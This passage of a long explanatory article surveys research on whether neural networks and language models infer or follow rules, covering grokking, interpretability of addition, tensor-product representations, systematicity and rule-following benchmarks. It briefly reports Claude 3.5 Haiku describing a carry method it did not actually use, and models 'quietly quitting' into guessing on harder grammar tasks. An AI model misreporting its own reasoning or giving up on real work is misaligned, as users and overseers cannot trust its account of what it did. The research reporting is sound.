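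This formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions markedly worse, and deleting everything else improved them. The network is therefore rule-based in the strict sense, because it uses one mechanism for every pair. A person would instead add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more.

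Whether a mechanism looks like a rule can also depend on how researchers analyze it. Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime, but earlier analyses found a clutter of all frequencies in them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that such a network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore only requires adding the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, which gives 3⁵, or 5. (The ordinary product, 12, is also 5 modulo 7.) When researchers order the numbers by exponent, the clutter reduces to a few clean frequencies.

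### Why the general method wins

The network had a working mechanism for the rule well before grokking, the sudden jump in its accuracy on held-out pairs. During training, Nanda and colleagues repeatedly deleted the five frequencies from the network's scores and measured how much worse the network did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes the deletion did no lasting harm, because the network was memorizing. The harm then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed low. After that, the memorized answers faded and held-out accuracy rose sharply.

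Nanda and colleagues attribute the fading to weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large weights. Training then minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where $L_{\text{prediction}}$ measures the errors on the training examples, the $\theta_i$ are the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why this penalty favors the general method. Even when every training answer is right, the network can reduce its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which normally takes larger weights. A mechanism that gives confident answers with small weights therefore gains at the expense of one that needs large weights. Memorizing takes more weight for nearly every added example, while the general method handles new examples without any change.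 With enough examples, the general method is cheaper.

The general solution takes over late because it is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues reproduced the delay in a simple simulation, in which the strength of the general solution was the product of two weights. Both weights started out very small, so neither could grow quickly until the other had grown.

Their theory also predicts a critical size for the training set, below which memorizing is more efficient than learning the rule. They confirmed this by further training a network that had already grokked on a dataset below that size. The network lost the rule and went back to memorizing. Near the critical size, one network ended up with a mixture of the two solutions and 83 percent accuracy on test cases. These results are strong evidence for the theory because nobody had reported either effect before.

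Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, however. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularization (a constraint that discourages overfitting). But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay, and whose weights grew throughout training. Varma and colleagues' account may well be right about training with weight decay, but something else must favor the general solution in networks trained without it.

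### How large models add

Large language models learn arithmetic from text that is mostly about other things. In March 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers divided the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognizable property such as "a number ending in 9", and traced how the features influenced one another.

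Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, neither of which carries a one. One path works with approximate sizes, so something near 36 plus something near 60 gives something near 92. The other works with last digits. The model has in effect memorized the one-digit addition table, including that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

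When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That method is correct, but the features behind the model's answer were the same as before, so it had not used the method it described. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right.

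The memorized entries in the model's addition table are small parts of a procedure that, like a rule, covers far more cases than are stored. The entry for 6 and 9 applies whatever the tens digits are, and it was also active in texts that never mention addition. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

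In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark find that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, much as the small network adds angles. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a 2024 study that found a split like the one in Claude, with slow waves tracking the approximate size of the answer and fast waves handling remainders. Nikankin and colleagues describe addition more modestly, as a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and together make the right answer the most probable.

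These accounts conflict less than their names suggest. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons that carry out addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The neurons form clusters, each of which computes the sum for waves of one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron that responds whenever the sum has a certain remainder when divided by 5 looks like a heuristic by itself, but it helps to build a wave with the rest of its cluster.

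Feucht and colleagues also show that the model uses these neurons for more than sums. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They tested this by copying activity from one prompt into another. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to a question about months, and activity from the August question made it answer 14 to a sum. For many questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activity still produced the correct sum, 30, which shows that the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result.

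Long sums show how the mechanism can fail. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B, another small open model, add three ten-digit numbers. In the school method, a carry is a whole number. In the model, they found a continuous quantity that the model in effect rounds down to get the carry:

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\cdots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so for the hundreds column $\Phi$ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

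The model holds this quantity with some noise, which Wen and colleagues estimate at a standard deviation of about 0.05. That noise is harmless when the value is 1.51, but at 0.99 it would push the value past 1 about 42 percent of the time and make the answer off by one. The model's errors did cluster where the value was near a whole number, as this account predicts. Pushing the model's internal vectors along the direction of a higher carry changed the digit it wrote, and a smaller push was enough when the value was near a threshold. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that some models make errors on such close carries independently at each position, which also fits a noisy mechanism.

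A network's method also depends on details that have little to do with arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the tokenizer determined whether circular representations emerged. If an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, which leads to circular representations. If the whole answer is one token, several methods work, and the training algorithm affects which one emerges. Small transformers that learn only arithmetic can also handle carries more strictly than Qwen does. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes circuits dedicated to the difficult carry cases, and the network reuses some of these circuits for subtraction.

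### Fillers and roles

Unlike the order of the numbers in "36 + 59", the order of the words in a sentence matters. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector per word, it would give "dogs chase cats" the same vector. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues tested the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's 1980s proposal for how networks avoid this problem.

The proposal splits a structure into fillers, such as "cats", and roles, such as "subject". Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product, written ⊗, binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of numbers. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the grid for "cats chase dogs" is

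$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

and "dogs chase cats" gives a different grid, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). In this simple case, the subject can be read straight from the first column. The general formula is

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

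where the $f_i$ are the filler vectors, the $r_i$ are the role vectors, and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result into a vector of the network's own size. After that step the vector looks like arbitrary numbers, but the structure is still in it.

McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, adjusts the parts of this formula until it reproduces a network's vectors as closely as possible. It then replaces the network's vectors with the formula's and checks whether the rest of the network still gives the right answers. The researcher has to choose the roles in advance, and the method fails if they are chosen badly. In networks that reverse lists of letters, roles that gave each letter's position from both ends worked almost perfectly, while a single role for all letters did very badly. Roles based on a letter's neighbors, similar to the scheme in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network,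 also did worse than position, even though they gave the formula 729 roles instead of 21.

The seven language models were Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. The method requires public weights, so the study excludes the strongest commercial models. For each model, McCoy and colleagues took the vector of the period at the end of a sentence and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. The decoder did as well on the formula's vectors as on the real ones for simple sentences, and better for complex sentences, at 96 percent against 71 percent in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors are a noisy version of the clean structure. The roles that worked best here recorded word order, not grammar.

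A decoder can extract information that the model never uses. So McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20b's vectors for the whole problem, in every layer, with the formula's output. They tested this on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, running short programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. This time, the best roles reflected each task's own structure, such as "adjective of the object".

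The formula also lets researchers edit part of a representation. To turn "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", they subtract the vector for "clever" as subject adjective and add the vector for "clever" as object adjective. The model then behaves as if it had been given the second sentence. In one set of tests, where GPT-OSS had to put sentences into the present tense, moving adjectives from object to subject worked 98 percent of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks was 90.3 percent. Changing a filler worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's vector. Changing a role usually required editing the vectors of other words too, so the model seems to spread information about structure over the whole sentence.

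McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the networks have a separate, unrelated vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject". They withheld some combinations while fitting the formula, then tested it on those combinations. The formula did much better than guessing for nearly all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This result would be very unlikely unless the networks combined fillers and roles in a consistent way.

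### The systematicity challenge

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain systematicity, a basic property of thought by which anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A symbol system has this property almost automatically, because it represents either sentence by arranging the same three parts. A network could in principle learn one sentence and not the other, so a theory of the mind as a network still has to explain why no mind understands only one of them.

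Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that correct behavior alone doesn't meet this challenge. They imagine a language with only four sentences, equivalent to "a sees a", "a sees b", "b sees a" and "b sees b". A system that stored all four as a list would behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four and never just three.

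Goodale and Mascarenhas also dispute that the best-known candidate behaves systematically. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many tiny artificial languages, in which some words stand for colored discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The network could then interpret new phrases in a new language of the same kind. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested it on 100 random phrases, varying which words stood for which colors. It was always right on 51 of them and always wrong on 25. On one phrase, accuracy was 62 percent when the new color was green and 16 percent when it was yellow. The network had trained on operations that produce two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. Another version, trained without operations that produce four discs, couldn't reliably learn those either.

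These failures are strong evidence against the claim that this network had learned "repeat *n* times" as a rule. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test. In their paper, which came out in June 2026, two months before McCoy and colleagues', they conclude more broadly that networks without special built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. They credit Smolensky's tensor products with giving networks something like the parts of a symbolic expression, but regard them as a special design. McCoy and colleagues found that ordinary networks develop something close to that design without anyone building it in, which is a serious problem for part of Goodale and Mascarenhas's conclusion.

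Systematicity remains largely unexplained. McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of the vectors, but not how the network produces it or why training leads to it. The work on grokking suggests that reusable parts may be more efficient than a separate entry for every combination. Nobody has shown that this happens in language models, and it would make systematicity a likely result of training, not a guaranteed one. McCoy and colleagues also note that networks often fail on new combinations. For example, a network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject may make errors when the word appears as an object. They suggest that networks may build structured representations only for combinations they have encountered. Their own test doesn't settle this, because it withheld combinations from the formula but not from the network's training.

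A rule also requires an operation that acts on the structured representation. To turn an active sentence into a passive one, a model must represent which noun is the object and have an operation that moves the object to the front, whatever noun it is. Researchers know both parts in the modular addition network, where the angles are the representation and the trigonometric identities are the operation. In GPT-OSS, the successful edits show that some later computation depends on the roles, but they don't show what that computation is. Researchers also can't assume that a model uses the structure they find. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, which would be ideal for counting past December, yet Feucht and colleagues found no sign of that circle where the model does the addition.

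*Assign and Add* (2026) comes closer to showing an operation that works on a variable. It studies a small transformer trained on modular addition problems, some of which gave the numbers directly and others through variables. Attention fetches the relevant values, and the same circuit adds them in both cases. This is the kind of mechanism Pinker and Prince found missing from the past-tense network, since the addition doesn't depend on where the numbers came from. Evidence for natural language is weaker. Chen, Miller and colleagues trained language models on sentences related by grammatical transformations (*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, 2026). The models learned abstract structure but had only limited success in using it to form new combinations.

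## Following a rule that is stated

A model that receives a rule in its prompt doesn't have to infer the rule, but it still has to apply it. Suppose a prompt says that "+" means subtraction and then asks for 7 + 2 + 1. The model has to read the definition, connect it to both plus signs, and subtract twice to get 4. It also has to override the usual answer, 10, which is correct almost everywhere in its training data. A model can fail at any of these steps, and some experiments can distinguish between the failures.

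### Finding the rule that applies

Putting rules in the prompt often helps. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on addition in bases 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, for example, 5 + 6 is written as 12, meaning one nine and two ones. They had GPT-4 work through practice problems, kept the rules that usually led to correct answers, and added them to the prompt for new problems. Average accuracy rose from 57 to 78 percent.

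A correct rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the rules that GPT-4 had found. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 21 to 48 percent on questions about family relationships, such as who is whose aunt, but only from 21 to 24 percent on the arithmetic. Even GPT-4 struggled to pick out the relevant rule from a long list until Zhu and colleagues sorted the rules into labeled groups.

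Programming languages allow a stricter test, because formal rules can define exactly what every symbol does. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models programs in a small C-like language, together with its rules. To check that the models could read the notation, they first asked them to match an English description to one of five formal rules, or the reverse. Most models were nearly perfect, so their later failures probably did not come from misunderstanding individual rules.

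Choosing rules for an actual program was harder. In one task, models had to list, in order, the rules that a piece of code uses, but they didn't have to track changing variables. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two formats, a coarse one and a fine one that splits each operation into smaller steps. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, gave the right list for 92 percent of programs with the coarse rules but 49 percent with the fine ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99 percent with the coarse rules and 94 percent with the fine ones.

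A model can also identify what is wrong with a program and still pick the wrong rule. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-line program with a "continue" command outside any loop, which the language forbids. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B identified the program as invalid but cited the rule about "break", a similar command.

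### Rules that conflict with habits

Thimmaiah and colleagues changed their language in two ways. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". In the other, they replaced the familiar symbols with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models rarely encounter. A model needs the supplied rules in both versions, but only the swapped symbols have familiar meanings that can lead it to a wrong answer.

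The main task was to predict the final value of every variable. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on short programs written by people, with the coarse rules:

| Model | Usual symbols, no rules given | Usual symbols, rules given | New symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, with written reasoning | 75 | 75 | 56 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 94 | 79 |
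| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 94 | 97 |

Written reasoning raised Llama's accuracy with new symbols from 12 to 56 percent, so it could look up unfamiliar definitions and apply them. With swapped symbols, Llama scored 4 percent without written reasoning and 3 percent with it. This near-total failure must come mostly from the conflict with what Llama had learned before, which written reasoning didn't help it overcome.

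The first column shows why ordinary accuracy is poor evidence of rule following. GPT-5-mini got every program right without seeing any rules, presumably because it had already learned how such languages work. So when it gets the same programs right with the rules in its prompt, it may not be using the rules.

The format of the rules also strongly affects scores. With swapped symbols, QwQ-32B scored 71 percent with the coarse rules and 7 percent with the fine ones, while o3-mini did better with the fine ones. A single score therefore shouldn't be taken as a measure of a model's general ability to override a habit.

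Gemini 2.5 Pro could almost completely override the usual meanings of symbols, at least in short programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, its accuracy was 69 percent with the usual symbols but 26 or 39 percent with swapped ones, depending on the format.

To test whether the long calculations were to blame, Marinov and colleagues simplified the task so that a model only had to say whether a program was valid and, if not, which rule it broke. They took 491 valid programs and made five invalid versions of each, with a different error in each version. On short programs with the coarse rules, DeepSeek-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, scored 99 percent with the usual symbols and 77 percent with swapped ones.

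Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on habits instead of systematically applying the rules. When symbols are swapped, however, much of the loss may come from a single habit, reading the division sign in its usual sense, while the models still largely follow the other rules. Of the five errors, only division by zero involves a symbol whose meaning changed. It accounts for one program in six, so a model that missed all of these cases and nothing else would lose about 17 points, close to the median loss of 19 points on short programs.

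These models' accuracy fell more with new symbols, by a median of 32 points. The new symbols also replaced "break" and "continue", and accuracy fell most on errors involving those two commands. DeepSeek-Qwen-32B was an exception, with 98 percent accuracy under the coarse rules.

### Applying a rule many times

A model that applies a rule correctly once may still fail when it has to apply it hundreds of times. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates this problem. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs keys with numbers, and each turn lists keys whose numbers the model must look up and add to a running total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so any error is an error in carrying out the instructions.

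A difference in per-step reliability that is too small to notice on short tasks can decide whether a model completes a long one. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *T* steps all succeed with probability $p^T$. A model that is 99.9 percent reliable per step completes a thousand steps without error 37 percent of the time, while one that is 99.99 percent reliable does so 90 percent of the time.

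In *RELIC* (2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues made the number of steps adjustable by using context-free grammars. Such a grammar is a list of rules for replacing one symbol with others until only words remain. A very small one might have these rules:

- Sentence → Subject Verb
- Subject → Article Noun
- Article → "the", Noun → "dog", Verb → "barks"

Starting from Sentence, the rules give Subject Verb, then Article Noun Verb, and finally "the dog barks". The grammar generates no other string, so a model should accept this one and reject "dog the barks". RELIC uses made-up symbols such as "t64" in place of words, so knowing English doesn't help. In larger grammars, one symbol can have many replacements, and the model has to search for a combination that produces the string. With standard methods, the work grows in proportion to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so doubling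 the length takes eight times as much work.

Petty and colleagues generated 200 random grammars, with up to 500 rules of each kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. They gave models the grammar but no example strings, because examples might let a model tell good strings from bad ones without using the rules. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4 percent, GPT-4.1-mini 63.4 percent and o4-mini 59.2 percent, while three small open models did no better than guessing. The researchers tested OpenAI's models in April and May 2025.

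Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but every model fell to chance or below as the number of rules that replace one symbol with two others approached 500. Accuracy also dropped quickly as strings got longer, most sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. The ungrammatical strings were random sequences of words from the grammar, and nearly grammatical strings would probably have been harder to identify.

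The models' written reasoning shows how they failed. On easy cases, the GPT-4.1 models worked through the rules. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, correctly derived a five-symbol string by applying one rule three times in a row. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the responses, and its labels indicate that the models increasingly guessed from superficial features on longer strings. One model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

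As strings got longer, the models also reasoned more at first and then less, although they had used only about a tenth of the space available to them. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but these models also wrote less on longer strings, where any sound method would require more. So they probably switched to guessing too.

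Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models to write out a record of every rule application and every intermediate value. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had predicted the final values of short programs almost perfectly, produced a completely correct record for only 25 to 35 percent of them. Seven of the eleven models never produced one. This measure is strict, because a single error makes a record incorrect, but it shows that a model can reach the right result without being able to reproduce the steps the rules prescribe.

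Training can make the steps more reliable. In 2024, language models that had learned to add short numbers usually failed on longer ones. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) put the rules of column addition into the input and trained models to recite the relevant rule before carrying out each step. After training on numbers with one to five digits, the models added numbers with up to 12 digits with over 95 percent accuracy, more than 40 percentage points better than models trained to write out intermediate steps without the rules. As few as 100 training examples were enough.

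Reciting a rule puts it right next to the step that needs it, so the model doesn't have to search for it again. The digit counts are now dated, but the comparison is still useful because both methods taught the models to work step by step and only one also stated the rules.

### The dispute over supplied algorithms

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models did no better on certain puzzles when the prompt contained the solution method. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

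The standard algorithm reduces each puzzle to a smaller one. To move *N* disks, first move the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disk to its destination, and finally move the other *N* − 1 on top of it. If $M(N)$ is the number of moves, then

$$M(N)=2M(N-1)+1=2^N-1$$

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models had to write out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to zero on larger puzzles. They failed at about the same point when the prompt included the algorithm. As in RELIC, the models wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard.

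In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected to how the study measured failure. Some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, but the study counted models as failing when they didn't solve them. On the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes cut their answers short and explained that a full list of moves would be too long. Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

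The objection about the river puzzle was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable versions. They kept their conclusion because models had already failed on much smaller versions of that puzzle. The argument about length is less convincing. Lawsen estimated that the models had room to write out the solution for at least 12 disks, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. If the models had merely stopped early, their lists of moves would have been incomplete but correct.

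A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the failures either, because something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an error about once every 40 moves, as a first error near move 40 might suggest, it would solve the 31-move puzzle less than half the time, but it solved it nearly every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

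Lawsen's programs suggest that supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help because the models had already learned it and had trouble carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they saw the same pattern in Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers trade places along a line. Models failed there with only four checkers of each color, which takes 24 moves. The evidence on both puzzles fits the view that these models could have a correct procedure and still be unable to follow it step by step themselves. A model that can run code doesn't need to, but Shojaee and colleagues excluded such tools to test the model's own execution.

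Both sides tested models from mid-2025 or earlier. The strongest late-2026 models score near-perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is indirect evidence of progress because a player has to keep using the rules it has discovered until the game ends.

### Translating from a grammar book

A grammar book seems like a natural test of whether a model can follow stated rules. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, in the prompt and asked them to translate. The models had seen almost no Kalamang in training, so any success had to come largely from the prompt.

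A grammar book contains both explanations and example sentences with translations. A model can learn from the examples that a certain word means "fish" and where the verb usually goes, without using any stated rule. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the explanations and examples separately. They found that nearly all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani.

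Successful translation from a grammar book is therefore mostly evidence that models can learn from examples. This doesn't rule out that they can use grammatical explanations, since translation may depend more on matching words and phrases than on knowing the grammar. RELIC avoids this ambiguity by leaving out examples. A computer can also check every RELIC answer, whereas few people can judge a translation into Kalamang.

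### Rules stated in training text

A model may also have to use a rule that it read during training but that the prompt doesn't repeat. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. AI developers rely on something similar when they train models on model specs or constitutions.

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested whether models can follow rules stated only in their training text. They trained models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, such as Pangolin, which always answers in German, but included no examples of the chatbots' answers. Some models then behaved as described when a prompt gave them a chatbot's role, but only if the training text had described the behavior in many different wordings.

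Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can connect a description it has read with behavior it sees later. Besides Pangolin, they used the chatbots Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about the chatbots, again without examples of the behavior. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one chatbot's pattern, and asked the model its name.

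After German replies, GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin. It did poorly on the other two names, and even became less likely to call itself Axolotl after replies full of words beginning with vowels. It was better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot. So GPT-4o could connect a description to its instances, but not reliably.

In another experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on replies in which a gradually increasing share of words began with vowels. A model that had read the descriptions picked up the pattern more strongly than one that had not, even though both were trained on the same kind of examples. In the Bayesian terms of the number game, the descriptions seem to have raised the prior probability of one rule, so that the examples could establish it more easily.

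To compare learning from a prompt with learning from fine-tuning fairly, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models the same information both ways in a 2025 study. They used invented facts so that pretraining couldn't help. Overall, models drew inferences more flexibly when the facts were in the prompt. For instance, a model that reads "daxes are larger than wugs" in its prompt can readily conclude that wugs are smaller than daxes, while a model fine-tuned on the same statement may not. Fine-tuned models improved when their training text also included inferences that a model had drawn from the facts in a prompt.

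Models therefore reason more easily with a rule in the prompt, but every prompt has to include it. A model retains a rule it learned from training text, but may not recognize when the rule applies. The table compares both kinds of stated rules with inferred ones.

| | Stated rule | Inferred rule |
|---|---|---|
| How a model acquires it | By reading it in a prompt or in training text | From examples, which may fit several rules |
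| How a model applies it | By finding the relevant rule and carrying out each step | Through a mechanism that the examples activate or that training builds, often without written steps |
| How people check it | By comparing the model's steps and answers with the text | By testing new cases on which the possible rules disagree, or by examining the network |
| How people revise it | By editing the prompt, or by further training if the rule came from training text | By adding examples that rule out the unwanted rule, in the prompt or in further training |
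| How it fails | The model picks the wrong rule, slips during a long task, starts guessing or falls back on a habit | The model learns a shortcut, memorizes answers or settles on a rule that nobody intended |

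## Tests that separate a rule from similarity to past cases

A correct answer is evidence that a model uses a rule only if the rival explanation, similarity to past cases, makes that answer less likely. An answer changes the odds between the two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

$$\frac{P(\text{rule}\mid\text{answer})}{P(\text{similarity}\mid\text{answer})}=\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{rule})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{similarity})}\times\frac{P(\text{rule})}{P(\text{similarity})}$$

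The rule and similarity accounts both predict "ricked" as the past tense of the invented verb "rick", so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and that answer barely changes the odds. Their predictions differ for "cring". If a rule makes "cringed" 95 percent likely and similarity to "sing" makes it 30 percent likely, the answer "cringed" roughly triples the odds that the model is using a rule.

Cases that separate a rule from similarity are hard to find, because more than one rule is usually possible. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* reports that both people and language models sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of the invented noun "sungus". This answer counts against a single rule that adds "-s" or "-es", but it could come from either similarity to "fungus" or a narrower rule that turns "-us" into "-i".

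An experimenter can test whether a model follows a stated rule without showing it any examples. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to models only in words, with no sample output. They chose features for these languages that conflict with familiar patterns of text. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model. Tests of inferred rules can't leave out examples, because the model learns the rule from them, and those examples also give it something to imitate.

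### Held-out combinations

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used a design called the partial-exposure test. The learner sees three of the four combinations of two features and has to label the fourth. With colors, shapes and two made-up labels, it looks like this:

| Combination | Color | Shape | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
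| AX | Red | Circle | zup |
| AW | Red | Square | zup |
| BW | Blue | Square | fep |
| BX (held out) | Blue | Circle | ? |

Color alone predicts every label the learner has seen, so a learner that uses the simplest rule calls the blue circle a fep. A learner that goes by overall similarity should choose each label about half the time, because the blue circle shares its color with a fep and its shape with a zup.

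Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch on pairs of number vectors representing color and shape. When the labels stayed fixed throughout training and the network had to store them in its weights, it always labeled the held-out combination by the rule. In another experiment, the labels changed from one sequence to the next, and the network had to read them from the 12 labeled examples before each question. Using the rule or similarity would have worked equally well during this training. On the partial-exposure test, the network split its answers evenly between the two labels, as expected if it relied on similarity. If it had been guessing, it would also have chosen a third label that appeared in the sequences.

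Language models behaved differently when Chan and colleagues gave them the test in words. The three models had 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. Because a model might favor color or shape regardless of the examples, the researchers also measured its choices when both features predicted the labels equally well, as when all the examples are red circles and blue squares. The 70-billion model favored color in this control. When only one feature predicted the labels, it relied on that feature more than in the control, whether the feature was color or shape. The effect was weaker in smaller models, and the smallest relied almost entirely on similarity.

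Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to generalize by rule from a prompt because language is full of simple rules. A small transformer also learned to do this when it was trained on sequences that required it, which supports their explanation. Making the small transformers bigger did not make them generalize by rule, so size alone doesn't explain the trend.

The test shows whether a learner has singled out the feature that matters, but not whether it has learned a rule. Suppose a learner stores every example and compares objects by giving color a weight of *w* and shape a weight of 1 − *w*. The blue circle then matches the fep with strength *w* and the nearest zup with strength 1 − *w*. With *w* at 0.9, this learner answers "fep" 90 percent of the time and appears to follow a rule. An answer of "zup" is ambiguous too, because the rule "only blue squares are feps" fits all three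 examples and makes the blue circle a zup. HERO'S JOURNEY guards against this ambiguity with identifiability conditions that fix the form of the rule in advance. In the test here, the three examples determine the blue circle's label only if the learner assumes that a single feature decides it.

### Removing a block of neighbors

In arithmetic, an experimenter can remove cases similar to a test problem from the training data and check whether the model still solves it. Hu and colleagues used this method to find out how models add without reciting the rules of addition, before teaching models to recite them.

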